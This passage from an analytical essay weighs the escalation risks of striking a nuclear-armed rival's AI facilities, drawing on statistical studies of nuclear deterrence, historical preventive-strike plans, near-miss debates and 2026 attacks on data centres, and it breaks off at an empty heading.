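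His estimate implied that nuclear-armed pairs were about 2.7 million times less likely to go to war. If an ordinary pair of hostile states fought one war every 250 years, a nuclear-armed pair would fight one every 675 million years. But India and Pakistan fought at Kargil a year after their nuclear tests of 1998. A 2013 post on a London School of Economics (LSE) blog attributes the 2.7 million figure to a computational error. Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, re-examined the question with methods they considered more suitable. They found that nuclear-armed pairs were not significantly less likely to fight wars, and no more or less prone to low-level fighting.

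Estimates of this kind are unstable because wars between nuclear-armed states are rare. Suppose the data contain 500 pair-years (a pair-year is one pair of states observed for one year) in which both states had nuclear weapons, and that comparable pairs without them fought one war every 250 pair-years. We would then expect two wars if nuclear weapons made no difference.

| Wars counted between nuclear-armed pairs | Rate compared with other pairs |
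|---|---|
| None | Zero |
| One (Kargil) | Half |
| Two (Kargil and the Ussuri fighting) | The same |

If the record contains no wars between nuclear-armed states, the best-fitting effect of nuclear weapons is infinitely large, and software running an ordinary regression may stop at an enormous, meaningless number. Yet even if nuclear weapons had no effect, there would be a 13% chance of seeing no wars. With one war, the best estimate is that nuclear weapons cut the rate of war in half, but the data would be consistent with anything from about a hundredth of the normal rate to nearly three times it. With two wars, the apparent effect disappears. Whether the 1969 Ussuri fighting counts as a war depends on a disputed death toll, so a few hundred deaths could determine whether nuclear weapons seem to prevent wars.

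Bell and Miller's finding of no significant difference therefore leaves room for a large effect in either direction. They also found more low-level conflict, though not more war, when only one state in a pair had nuclear weapons, apparently because states expand their interests after acquiring them. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden* (2023) challenges this second finding. Bell and Miller used all pairs of states, including many with little reason to fight, and a method that largely treats the pairs as alike. The later paper handles the differences between pairs in other ways, and finds that the emboldening effect is less robust and that other states are less likely to target a nuclear-armed state in military disputes.

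The comparison has a selection problem of its own, because states do not acquire nuclear weapons at random. India and Pakistan were bitter rivals long before either had the bomb, and that rivalry helps explain why both wanted it. In a simple comparison, hostility that existed before the weapons may therefore look like an effect of them.

*Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) models rivals that may have an incentive to use nuclear weapons first, for example because they could destroy the other side's ability to retaliate. In the model, such an incentive makes conventional war much less likely, because both sides can see that it might turn nuclear. If that is right, the record of clashes comes mostly from pairs in which neither side had much reason to strike first, and the most dangerous pairs are missing from it. An AI project that seemed likely to undermine a rival's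 nuclear deterrent could turn a stable pair into an unstable one, for which past clashes would offer little guidance.

### What the studies can tell a planner

Correcting for selection cannot produce an estimate of nuclear risk from these data. A regression compares cases in which something happened with cases in which it did not, but no crisis between nuclear-armed states has ended in nuclear use. Researchers therefore study lesser outcomes, such as victory in a crisis, compliance with a threat or a violent response.

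A less severe outcome, such as a violent response to a strike, can become rarer while the risk of nuclear use rises. Suppose half of all strikes provoke a violent response and 1% of those responses lead to nuclear use, for an overall risk of 0.5%. Another way of striking provokes a violent response only a quarter of the time, but does so by damaging the victim's military communications. If 4% of those responses lead to nuclear use, the overall risk doubles to 1%. A study that measured only violent responses would make the second method look safer.

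The evidence is more useful for judging what a strike would achieve politically. A government should not count on its nuclear arsenal to make the victim accept the loss of a data centre. Sechser and Fuhrmann found that nuclear weapons gave no advantage in coercive threats, and the best evidence that they do comes from Kroenig's study of 26 disputes. The government also should not assume that nuclear weapons on both sides would rule out a conventional war, because estimates of that effect are too uncertain.

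Beardsley and colleagues' results give somewhat better support for pressure without violence. Challengers with very large military budgets, which the United States and China both have, were more likely to get a non-violent response when their own first move was non-violent. A diplomatic demand or a sanction backed by visible military strength would fit that pattern, but a missile strike on a data centre would open the crisis with violence.

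## Strikes that were considered and not carried out

A strike that a government quietly dropped can be counted only if someone finds out about it. Historians know of quite a few, mostly from declassified memos and the recollections of retired officials. Many of the best-documented cases concern nuclear programmes. They are useful here because the would-be attackers had the motive that MAIM assumes, which is to stop a rival before it gains a powerful new capability.

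### Counting plans as well as attacks

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, used data from 1941 to 2000 to study when states attack the nuclear facilities of countries that do not yet have nuclear weapons. Most conflict data sets record only what states did, but theirs also includes cases in which a government seriously considered a strike and did not carry it out.

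Fuhrmann and Kreps found that a state was more likely to attack, or to consider attacking, if it had a history of violent conflict with the target, if the target was highly authoritarian, or if the two had divergent foreign policy interests. In 2020 other researchers reran the original code on the same data and got the same estimate for violent conflict. The estimate is 2.8 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The size of the effect is very uncertain, with a 95% range for the coefficient of about 0.9 to 4.8.

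In an earlier version of the 2010 study, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) reported that neither possible military retaliation nor international condemnation seemed to deter attackers. If so, the clashes on record would be a fairer sample. But the 2010 study covers only targets without nuclear weapons, so it can't test whether fear of nuclear retaliation deters attackers. Also, a country strong enough to hit back hard is often one whose bomb would be especially frightening, so its strength would make a strike both more dangerous and more tempting. In a regression, these two effects could cancel out. Schub (2017), in *Unfair fights*, finds that preventive conflict is more likely when the attacker starts out much stronger than the target, which suggests that weakness does make a country more likely to be attacked.

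Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* reports that states had attacked nuclear facilities in countries without nuclear weapons more than a dozen times since 1941. For the period up to 2000, it also names nine pairs of states in which one considered such an attack on the other but did not carry it out. For example, Egypt had plans to destroy Israel's Dimona plant in 1967, and in the 1970s Moscow asked Washington to help it attack a nuclear plant in South Africa.

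The attacks that states did carry out were on targets that were much safer to attack. The Allies hit a Norwegian plant that supplied Nazi Germany's nuclear programme. Iran and then Israel bombed Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1980 and 1981, Iraq bombed Iran's Bushehr plant during their war, and the United States bombed Iraqi sites in the 1990s. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian sites in June 2025. None of these targets belonged to a state with nuclear weapons. The exception to this pattern came in 1991, when Iraq fired Scud missiles at Dimona in Israel, which already had nuclear weapons, but the missiles came nowhere near the plant.

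### Washington and the Chinese bomb, 1963–64

President John F. Kennedy mused about sending an "anonymous airplane" to destroy China's nuclear plants. In *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, Burr and Richelson (2000) used declassified files to show that his government also studied military options. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the US armed services, listed ways to coerce China that ranged from propaganda and sabotage to air raids and a tactical nuclear strike. In December they finished a plan to bomb the plants with conventional weapons. The plan required a great many sorties, which is probably why the Chiefs also suggested studying a nuclear attack on the same plants.

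Taiwan's government proposed a commando raid. Kennedy asked whether it was really possible to fly 300 to 500 men to somewhere as remote as the plant at Baotou without losing the planes.

American officials worried from the start that a strike on China would lead to a wider war. In an April 1963 study, the Joint Chiefs called overt force "unrealistic" and warned that China might well retaliate and the conflict spread. They thought Soviet cooperation could determine whether that happened or China quickly backed down. American envoys raised the subject with Soviet officials in May and July 1963 and again in September 1964, without success.

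Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, finished a study of the options for attacking China's nuclear plants in April 1964. He thought an attack would delay the program by perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably have rebuilt the plants underground. The United States might not know where all the targets were, and China might hit back at Taiwan or at American bases in Asia. Even if Washington attacked only in response to Chinese aggression elsewhere, Beijing or Moscow could misread a limited strike as the start of a major assault on the mainland. Such a misreading is still the main worry about limited strikes. Johnson also argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia, so there was less to gain by stopping it.

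On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson agreed with his senior advisers that it was better to let China test a bomb than to attack without provocation. China tested one a month later. Burr and Richelson write that Johnson held back because he wanted no confrontation with China, was running for election on a peace platform, and had no Soviet backing. They add that he may have come to think he could live with a Chinese bomb. Fear of a wider war clearly mattered a lot, but the files don't show whether it would have been enough on its own to prevent a strike.

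The CIA expected China's first bomb to use plutonium from a reactor at Baotou. The bomb instead used uranium enriched at Lanzhou, in a plant that the CIA believed was behind schedule. A raid on Baotou alone would have risked war without stopping the test.

### Moscow and the Chinese bomb, 1969

Five years later, China had nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union was considering an attack. Of the four cases, this is the closest to a strike on a nuclear-armed rival's AI facilities, and one of the hardest to reconstruct. In August 1969, after months of border fighting, Boris Davydov, a Soviet diplomat in Washington, asked an American official how the United States would react if Moscow destroyed China's nuclear facilities. Fuhrmann judges that the Soviet Union seriously contemplated a strike, but Burr and Richelson leave open whether Moscow meant its threats.

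Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, wrote in his memoirs that the defence minister had wanted a massive nuclear attack on China, while another senior officer warned that the war would never end. If so, the leadership was divided partly over the risk of escalation to a long war. But this account rests only on Shevchenko's memory of what he had heard.

Much of the other evidence comes from American files. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2001), a research institute in Washington, show that some US officials thought a Soviet attack on Chinese nuclear facilities was possible. One of them, John Holdridge, told a Soviet diplomat that the fighting could grow if "some junior lieutenant" made a wrong decision (National Security Archive, 2001). These papers are good evidence of what Washington feared, but not of what the Soviet leadership decided.

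According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023), news of the Soviet approaches to other governments convinced Chinese leaders that the nuclear threats were credible. They left Beijing and put China's small nuclear force on full alert, the only time China has done so. Border talks opened in October.

Moscow may have dropped the strike because the threat alone had led China to negotiate, or because it feared a long war or a Chinese nuclear reply. It may also have been bluffing all along. An attack that autumn would have hit a government that expected one and had its nuclear weapons ready, so it would be rash to assume that the fighting would have ended with the strike.

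### Kahuta and Yongbyon

India considered destroying Pakistan's uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta at least three times: in 1982 and 1984 under Indira Gandhi, and in 1986–87 under her son Rajiv. According to Fuhrmann, both hoped to do it jointly with Israel. Indira Gandhi approved a plan, but India called it off at the last minute.

India held back partly because its officials expected international condemnation. Another reason may have been that Pakistan could retaliate in kind, since Pakistani officials were considering attacks on Indian nuclear sites in 1984. Fuhrmann thinks it possible, "and perhaps likely", that an Indian raid would have led to war. Pakistan may have been close to a usable bomb by 1987 but probably had none in 1982 or 1984, so the war Indian leaders had to fear in the early 1980s was conventional. In 1988 the two governments agreed not to attack each other's nuclear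 facilities.

In 1994 the United States planned a strike on North Korea's reactor complex at Yongbyon. International inspectors had found irregularities in North Korea's nuclear accounts, and the country had announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. William Perry, the US defence secretary, later wrote that Washington had been "prepared to risk a war to stop it". He was confident that American aircraft and missiles could destroy the plant, but feared that North Korea would respond by invading the South. North Korea had not tested a nuclear weapon, though US intelligence thought it might have enough plutonium for one or two.

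Fear of a large conventional war seems to have weighed more heavily in the North Korean crisis of 1994 than in the other cases, but it may not have decided the outcome. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang that June and helped open the way to a deal in which North Korea stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty in return for new power reactors. President Clinton therefore never had to choose between bombing Yongbyon and letting the programme run.

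In all four cases the potential attacker looked to another country for help or at least tolerance. The United States turned to the Soviet Union in 1963, the Soviet Union sounded out the United States in 1969, India looked to Israel, and an attack on Yongbyon would probably have needed South Korea. The Joint Chiefs hoped that Soviet backing would make China give way instead of fighting. It is hard to think of a country that could do the same for an American strike on a Chinese data centre.

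### What the archives leave out

The American files on China are among the best records of their kind, but they still have gaps. Burr and Richelson (2001) published a selection of them in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964*. They note that a covert-action study from November 1963 was unavailable and might not have survived. Robert Johnson's full study of April 1964 was still classified when they wrote, so they relied on summaries. Russia, India and Pakistan have released much less. If the United States seems unusually keen on planning strikes that it doesn't carry out, that may be partly because it declassifies more of its papers.

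A plan does not prove that anyone meant to use it, because armed forces draw up plans for many things their governments never intend to do. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote in 1988 that the discussions about China had been "talk, not serious planning or real intent". But the files show that he had tried to interest the Soviet ambassador in joint action.

Scholars can also read the same files and disagree about what to count. The political scientist Rachel Whitlark counts a leader as having considered force only if the leader involved part of the security bureaucracy and asked for feasibility studies. By that rule, Kennedy considered attacking China's nuclear programme and Lyndon Johnson did not. Volpe (2018), in *Article Review 91*, objects that Johnson had no need to order studies because Kennedy had already done so. After the Chinese nuclear test, Johnson also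 appointed a committee on the spread of nuclear weapons, which discussed using force. Whether Johnson counts as having considered a strike therefore depends on the rule, even though his presidency is well documented.

The most serious gap in the record is the strikes that nobody dared to propose. When the first Bush administration took up North Korea's programme, senior officials insisted on keeping force off the table because, Volpe notes, merely discussing it could have harmed their diplomacy. In 1964 White House staff told Richard Helms of the CIA to "keep his mouth shut" after he raised the question of action against China's nuclear plants. A president is unlikely to ask for a feasibility study of a strike that looks suicidal, so historians will find no record of it. The archives must also lack some fairly safe ideas that were dropped for trivial reasons, but the missing dangerous strikes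 matter more because each could raise the average risk a good deal.

### How far the missing strikes could move the rate

We can't observe what would have happened if India had bombed Kahuta, but we can work out how much such cases could matter by assuming first the best and then the worst about every missing outcome. Economists call this method worst-case bounds.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that leaders seriously considered 12 strikes. They carried out eight and shelved four. None of the eight escalated to full-scale war, conventional or nuclear. The rate of escalation to full-scale war over all 12 could then be anywhere from zero, if all four shelved strikes would have stayed limited, to 4/12, or 33%, if all four would have led to such a war. We cannot determine from the records of the eight strikes where in that range the true rate falls.

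In general, if leaders carried out *n* strikes, *e* of which escalated, and shelved *m* others, the bounds are:

lowest rate = e ÷ (n + m)

highest rate = (e + m) ÷ (n + m)

The gap between them is m ÷ (n + m), the share of strikes that leaders shelved. Narrowing it requires evidence or an assumption about those strikes, so better research on the strikes leaders carried out doesn't help.

| Assumption about the four shelved strikes | Rate over all 12 |
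|---|---|
| None | 0–33% |
| They would have escalated at the same rate as the eight | 0% |
| They would have escalated at least as often as the eight | 0–33% |
| One would certainly have stayed limited | 0–25% |
| Each had at most a 50% chance of escalating | 0–17% |
| Each had between a 10% and a 50% chance | 3–17% |

The last two rows give the rate one would expect on average, because they assign chances to the shelved strikes instead of definite outcomes.

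The four histories give little reason to think that the shelved strikes would have gone as well as the ones leaders carried out, since planners in Washington expected serious trouble in both 1964 and 1994. It is more plausible that the shelved strikes were at least as dangerous. But that assumption doesn't narrow the range here, because the rate for the strikes carried out was zero and no rate can be lower than that.

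Evidence about particular cases is more useful. If documents showed that a government had shelved a strike only because of bad weather, we might expect that strike to have gone like the eight that leaders carried out. Treating it as certain to have stayed limited would lower the upper bound to 25%. Historians could also put rough limits on the chance of full-scale war in each case. For Yongbyon, 10% looks like a safe minimum, given that Perry feared an invasion of the South, but a maximum of 50% would be much harder to defend.

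The 33% upper bound holds only if we know about every strike that leaders shelved. If they shelved another four that the archives don't record, the upper bound rises to 50%.

The bounds also don't account for luck in the strikes that went ahead. None of those eight strikes escalated to full-scale war, but the formula for zero events still gives a 95% upper limit of 31% on the risk of each. If their true risk was that high and all four shelved strikes would have led to full-scale war, the average risk over the 12 would be about 54%. Hardly anyone would think the average was that high, but the eight outcomes alone can't rule it out.

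Without further assumptions, the range for the four shelved strikes alone is 0 to 100%. This is the relevant range for a government considering a strike that earlier leaders would have shelved. An attack on a nuclear-armed rival's leading AI project is more like the Soviet plan of 1969 than like the bombing of Osiraq.

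## Near misses and the dispute over luck

No armed clash between nuclear-armed states has ended in nuclear use, but some episodes seem to have come closer than others. These near misses may supply some of the evidence missing from the record, because they show how far events went towards nuclear use before they stopped. The Stanford engineer Martin Hellman compares each year without a nuclear war to a coin toss that landed tails. If all 66 tosses fell flat at once, the coin is probably weighted heavily towards tails. If some teetered on edge first, heads is more likely than the count of tails alone suggests. However, historians often can't agree on whether a particular episode came close to nuclear war.

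### Risk as a chain of steps

Engineers who assess nuclear power plants break an accident down into the steps that would all have to go wrong. Hellman applied the method to a war between the United States and Russia that grows out of a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, set out his chain, which in simpler notation is:

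yearly risk of full-scale nuclear war = s × a × b × c

Here *s* is the number of events per year that could start such a crisis, *a* is the chance that one of them becomes a crisis, *b* is the chance that the crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, and *c* is the chance that this first use grows into a full-scale nuclear war. Each chance is conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

Hellman counted three possible starting events in 50 years, so s is 0.06 per year. One of the three, in 1962, became a full crisis, so a is about 0.33. Their product is about 0.02 per year, or one crisis every 50 years. No crisis has reached the last two steps, so he tried probabilities from 0.1 to 0.5 for each.

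| b and c | Yearly risk of nuclear use | Yearly risk of full-scale nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 each | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 0.3 each | 0.6% | 0.18% |
| 0.5 each | 1% | 0.5% |

Uncertainty about any step carries through to the final estimate. The guesses for b and c each span a factor of five, so their product spans a factor of 25. The average risk also depends on whether b and c are correlated. If each is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, and they are independent, the average risk of full-scale nuclear war is 0.18% a year. If they are always high together or low together, perhaps because the same recklessness drives both, the average is 0.26%.

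Counting more minor scares would not change any of this. If Hellman had found six starting events instead of three, s would have doubled and a would have halved, which still gives one crisis every 50 years. A long list of small incidents is therefore weak evidence that the risk is high. Near misses are useful only if they went far enough to help us estimate b.

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, had better data for a different chain of events, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and fires back. In the American system, officers hold a first conference when one type of sensor gives a warning, and a second if another type confirms it. They hold a third, which brings in the president, only if the warning is high-confidence. Between 1977 and 1983, they held about 1,000 first conferences, six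 second conferences and no third conferences.

Barrett and colleagues knew of only one case in either country in which a leader explicitly considered an immediate nuclear response to a warning. In 1995 Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a missile, and President Boris Yeltsin had to decide how to respond. To estimate how often a leader would launch, Barrett and colleagues used the same flat prior as Laplace's rule of succession. With one case and no launch, that prior gives an average launch probability of one in three, so the most important number in the chain comes mostly from the prior.

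Their estimate of the yearly risk averages 2%, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%, a 350-fold spread. They checked the average against history, but 37 years without such a war could rule out only averages above 8%.

The model assumes that in calm times American officers wanted confirmation from two types of sensor. In a crisis, it assumes, they could count the tension itself as one of the two confirmations, and could read the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack. Crises in the model last a few weeks and come perhaps once in 40 years, yet they account for about half the risk. A missile strike on a data centre would start a crisis of that kind, and it might also cut power or communications that the victim's warning system relied on. The thousand harmless alarms of 1977 to 1983 show how the system worked when neither side had just been bombed.

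Baum and colleagues later extended the model to 14 routes to nuclear war, including deliberate first strikes, and gave a formula for the total risk. They also collected 60 historical incidents. But they did not put numbers into the formula, because that would have taken too much guesswork and experts disagree about how close the incidents came to nuclear war.

### The thirteen cases on the Chatham House list

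*Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a report for the London research institute Chatham House, contains the best-known list of near misses, with 13 cases from 1962 to 2002. The stated test is that someone contemplated using nuclear weapons and nearly did so through misjudgement or misperception. Lewis and colleagues left out accidents with the weapons themselves. They also left out the Berlin crisis of 1961, because they thought the two sides had deliberately raised the stakes there as a hedge.

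Six of the cases show the range:

| Case | What went wrong | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet submarine B-59, 1962 | US ships dropped practice depth charges on a crew who couldn't reach Moscow | Fellow officers persuaded the captain to surface |
| US warning centre, 1979 | Someone left an exercise tape in the live system | Radar showed no missiles |
| US warning system, 1980 | A faulty chip reported 2,200 Soviet missiles | Other sensors showed nothing |
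| Soviet warning centre, 1983 | Satellites reported five American missiles | The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Notice of the launch apparently never reached Russian radar crews | Tracking showed that the rocket would land outside Russia |
| Kargil, 1999 | Pakistan reportedly began preparing its nuclear weapons | Pakistan withdrew under US pressure |

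Some entries fit the test only loosely. In 1962 Britain had its nuclear bombers ready to take off within 15 minutes (some crews recalled five), but Prime Minister Harold Macmillan was trying to avoid alarming Moscow. In the 1973 Arab–Israeli war, Israel's defence minister apparently asked to prepare a nuclear demonstration, and Prime Minister Golda Meir refused. Much of that story comes from one aide, who told it decades later.

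Even the Kargil case is uncertain. President Bill Clinton told Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, that Pakistan's army was readying nuclear weapons, and Sharif later said he had known nothing about it. General Pervez Musharraf, who commanded the army, wrote in his memoirs that Pakistan's nuclear weapons were not yet operational in 1999.

Kargil is the only one of the six undisputed limited clashes on the list by Lewis and colleagues. Four of the others happened after 2002. The sixth is the Ussuri fighting of 1969, when Moscow hinted at destroying China's nuclear plants and China put its nuclear force on full alert. That seems more dangerous than several of the cases on the list. Lewis and colleagues warn that so little information about China is public that a lack of known incidents there should not reassure anyone.

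### Kennedy's odds

The most quoted number in this debate is President Kennedy's estimate for the Cuban missile crisis, and people often misquote it. His speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, wrote in a 1965 biography that Kennedy later put the odds that the Soviet Union would go to war at "somewhere between one out of three and even". If Sorensen remembered correctly, this was one participant's estimate of the chance of any war with the Soviet Union. A retelling in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2012) gave it as the odds of nuclear war, and the Harvard Gazette (2007) attributed much the same odds to historians looking back.

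Kennedy's advisers often gave lower figures than he did. Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, reports that McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, put the risk at one in 100, and that the Treasury secretary saw no real risk of a nuclear exchange. Hellman thinks a similar crisis would have more than a 10% chance of becoming a full-scale nuclear war.

Kennedy's and Bundy's estimates could both have been right if Kennedy meant any war and Bundy meant a nuclear one. But then a war would have had only a 2–3% chance of turning nuclear, which later evidence makes hard to believe. Soviet troops in Cuba had short-range nuclear missiles to use against an American invasion, and most of Kennedy's advisers had favoured bombing the island and then invading it. Soviet veterans said that field commanders could have fired the missiles on their own authority, although orders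 published later show that Moscow forbade this during the crisis.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *A Scholarly Look at War by Ex-Aide to Presidents*, Bundy thought the danger fairly small because Kennedy and Khrushchev both knew what a nuclear exchange would mean. That is a good argument against either leader deliberately starting one, but it does not cover the captain of the submarine B-59, who thought the war had already begun. Bundy died in 1996, before the B-59 incident became widely known.

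Daniel Ellsberg, who had advised the Pentagon during the crisis, later changed his mind because of facts that no American knew for 30 or 40 years. The blog post *Ellsberg on the Cuban Missile Crisis* quotes him putting the danger on the worst day above one in ten. His figure is still a guess, but it takes the submarines into account, which the advisers could not do at the time.

### What insiders say about 2019 and 2025

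The most recent clashes between India and Pakistan came too late for the Chatham House list, and the people involved disagree about them. Mike Pompeo, then US secretary of state, wrote in his 2023 memoir, *Never Give an Inch*, that the world does not realise how close the two countries came to nuclear war in February 2019. An Indian counterpart woke him in Hanoi to say Pakistan was preparing its nuclear weapons and India was considering its next move. Pompeo then called Pakistan's army chief, who denied it and said he believed India was preparing its weapons.

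Ajay Bisaria, India's high commissioner in Islamabad at the time, thought Pompeo had exaggerated both the nuclear danger and the American role. Bisaria's memoir describes a conventional threat, with Pakistani officials alarmed by word that India had nine missiles aimed at their country. If Pompeo's account is right, each government believed, rightly or wrongly, that the other was preparing to use nuclear weapons. That would put the crisis partway along the chain, but several steps short of a launch.

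In May 2025 Pakistan's public signals were contradictory. On 10 May India hit several Pakistani air bases, including Nur Khan, which is close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. Pakistan's armed forces announced that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, the body that controls the weapons. Within hours the defence minister said no such meeting had taken place or was planned.

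President Trump then said the United States had stopped a nuclear conflict. India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, reportedly told members of parliament that the fighting had stayed conventional and that Pakistan had given no nuclear signals. Pakistan's most senior joint commander, General Sahir Shamshad Mirza, told Reuters that neither side had moved towards nuclear weapons, but warned that a miscalculation was always possible in a crisis.

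Everyone involved had a motive to shade their account. Trump wanted credit for the ceasefire, India does not want to admit that Pakistan's nuclear weapons restrain it, and both armies want to look responsible. Still, Indian and Pakistani officials agreed on little else about those four days, so the fact that both denied a nuclear alert is some evidence that there was none. On present evidence, it is not clear that anyone with the authority to launch considered doing so in either crisis.

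### Luck or safeguards

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan uncovered a series of accidents and false warnings in the American nuclear forces, several of them during the Cuban crisis. He argued that backup systems make an organisation more complicated and so create new ways for it to fail, and that organisations protecting their reputations are slow to learn. Benoît Pelopidas, one of Lewis's co-authors, has since argued that officials and scholars overrate how much control anyone had in these crises, and that luck is part of the reason they did not end in nuclear war.

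The French strategist Bruno Tertrais disagrees. In *"On the Brink" – Really?* (2017), he reviewed the alleged close calls since 1945 and concluded that none had come close to nuclear war. He credits cautious leaders and effective safeguards. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) briefly make a similar point in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, writing that accidents have often raised tensions but have not led to escalation, and that nuclear powers have spent vast sums on preventing it.

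The dispute is partly about what counts as luck. In 1983 Petrov was covering another officer's shift when he received a missile warning, which the rules required him to pass up at once. He reported a false alarm instead, because he doubted that the United States would start a war with five missiles. Tertrais can count this as caution because Petrov judged the warning sensibly, while Pelopidas can count it as luck because no rule had ensured that Petrov would be on duty or told him to reason that way.

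Their underlying disagreement is whether someone else in Petrov's position would have done the same and, if not, whether anything else would have stopped a launch. Some of the cases provide evidence on both points. In 1979 and 1980 other sensors contradicted the alarms, as the designers had intended. In 1983 the general staff and the Soviet leader would still have had to act on Petrov's report, and Lewis and colleagues accept that someone higher up might have reached the same conclusion as he did. The steep fall from 1,000 alarms to six to none also favours Tertrais, at least for peacetime.

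The B-59 incident supports Pelopidas's argument if the alarming version is true. The captain reportedly ordered the crew to ready a nuclear torpedo, and a senior officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him down. Three officers had to agree to a launch on B-59, while the other three submarines needed only the captain and the political officer to agree. However, B-59's political officer seems to have urged restraint too, and by some accounts the captain never came close to firing. The captain of another submarine had torpedoes readied mostly so that his political officer would not report him as timid.

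Better evidence could come from Soviet archives, which might show what Petrov's superiors would have done with his warning. Repeated drills would also help. If 50 duty officers faced a realistic version of Petrov's alarm without knowing it was a drill, and 48 rejected it, his decision would look much less like luck. Researchers could also check whether failures became rarer after repairs. The American case is discouraging, since the faulty chip caused its false alarm less than a year after the exercise tape did.

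If each of the 13 cases had carried a 30% chance of nuclear use, all of them would have ended safely only about 1% of the time. At 10% each, the figure is 25%, and at 1% each it is 88%. The cases are not fully independent, since four of them date from the weeks during and just after the Cuban crisis. Even so, because survival counts as ordinary evidence here, it is very unlikely that all 13 carried a high risk of nuclear use, though one or two easily could have.

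### What people learn from a lucky escape

A near miss can also change how much risk people accept afterwards. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who study decision-making at Georgetown University, showed this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008) and later work. In one experiment, people judged a manager who was short of time and launched an unmanned spacecraft without a peer review or a check on a possible design flaw. A third read that the mission went well. Another third read that the flaw caused trouble but the craft survived because of where the sun happened to be. The rest read that the sun was in the wrong place and the craft was lost.

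All three versions of the manager had made the same decisions. Participants, who included NASA staff as well as students, rated the lucky one about as highly as the successful one and blamed only the one who lost the craft.

In another experiment, participants drove a simulated Mars rover. They learned that a severe sandstorm was 95% likely, and that such a storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels. Half also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. Of that group, about 75% chose to drive on, compared with 13% of the others. Both groups knew the 40% figure, but those who knew about the earlier storms were more comfortable with it.

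Leaders who come through a limited clash don't know the true risk of nuclear use, so they have some reason to lower their estimate of it, but only slightly. An analyst who thinks a 1% and a 10% risk equally likely should move from 50% to only about 52% confidence in the lower one after one clash without nuclear use.

India may be an example of overlearning. Two months after the air strikes of February 2019, Prime Minister Narendra Modi told an election rally that India no longer feared Pakistan's nuclear threats, and in 2025 his government used far more force. That fits the rover experiment, but by then India had also bought better missiles and faced public anger over a new terrorist attack.

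The Cuban crisis seems to have had the opposite effect, since American–Soviet crises became rarer and milder afterwards. Later experiments by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin suggest why. People who see a near miss as a disaster that almost happened take more precautions, while those who see it as a disaster avoided take fewer. Kennedy and Khrushchev came away frightened, whereas India and Pakistan both claimed victory after May 2025. That is a worse frame of mind for planning the next strike, and a poor example for a government considering an attack on a rival's data centres.

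### Which near misses come to light

Governments decide which near misses become public. The American warning command stopped publishing its false-alarm figures in the mid-1980s, according to Barrett and colleagues. Lewis and colleagues write that the people responsible for an error seldom want to discuss it, and that the most open countries look the most accident-prone. Nine of their 13 cases involve the United States, the Soviet Union or Russia, and none involves China. They can't say whether their list is nearly complete or only a small part of the total.

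Secrecy keeps incidents out of the record, but participants can also exaggerate the ones that become public. A retired officer's story is more interesting if he averted a nuclear war than if he followed a checklist, and a former minister may want to seem braver or calmer than he was. Historians disagree even about well-documented episodes. NATO's 1983 exercise Able Archer is counted as a near miss because Soviet leaders may have mistaken it for cover for a real attack. But a Soviet general who served on the general staff that year said that nobody there had believed an attack was imminent. Chatham House (2022) acknowledges that there is still much debate about which cases were close calls.

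Knowing the outcome also distorts judgement. After a crisis ends peacefully, people can easily conclude that it was bound to, and writers can just as easily find a single moment that seems to have decided the outcome.

The definition of a near miss creates a further selection effect. Lewis and colleagues observe that human judgement has so far favoured caution, often against orders. But if an officer had decided otherwise and a weapon had been fired, the case would be listed as a nuclear attack instead. The cases of Petrov and Arkhipov therefore can't show how often people in their position hold back. To estimate that, researchers would need to know about every officer who ever received a false warning, including the many who reported it to superiors who quietly dismissed it.

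## Strikes on data centres in 2026

Before 2026 there was hardly any evidence of how a government would respond to the bombing of its data centres. In March of that year Iran attacked three Amazon data centres, and in the autumn Russia and Ukraine attacked each other's. Two of the Russian sites held supercomputers that the technology company Yandex used to train AI models. The strikes on those two sites are the closest real cases to the physical attacks in MAIM's escalation ladder, and Russia has thousands of nuclear weapons.

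### Iran's attack on Amazon

On 1 March, early in Iran's war with the United States, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* (2026), the attack damaged the buildings, disrupted their power and set off fire-suppression systems, which caused water damage. In September Amazon concluded that it could not restore data stored only at two of the sites. Most customers had recovered by then, using backups or copies in other regions.

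The March attack on Amazon's data centres is weak evidence about nuclear risk. Amazon is an American company, but the data centres were in two countries without nuclear weapons, and the United States was already fighting Iran. In October Iran's security chief warned that data centres and undersea cables would be targets if the fighting resumed, so Iran's leaders apparently concluded that the March attack was worth repeating.

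### Russia and Ukraine trade strikes

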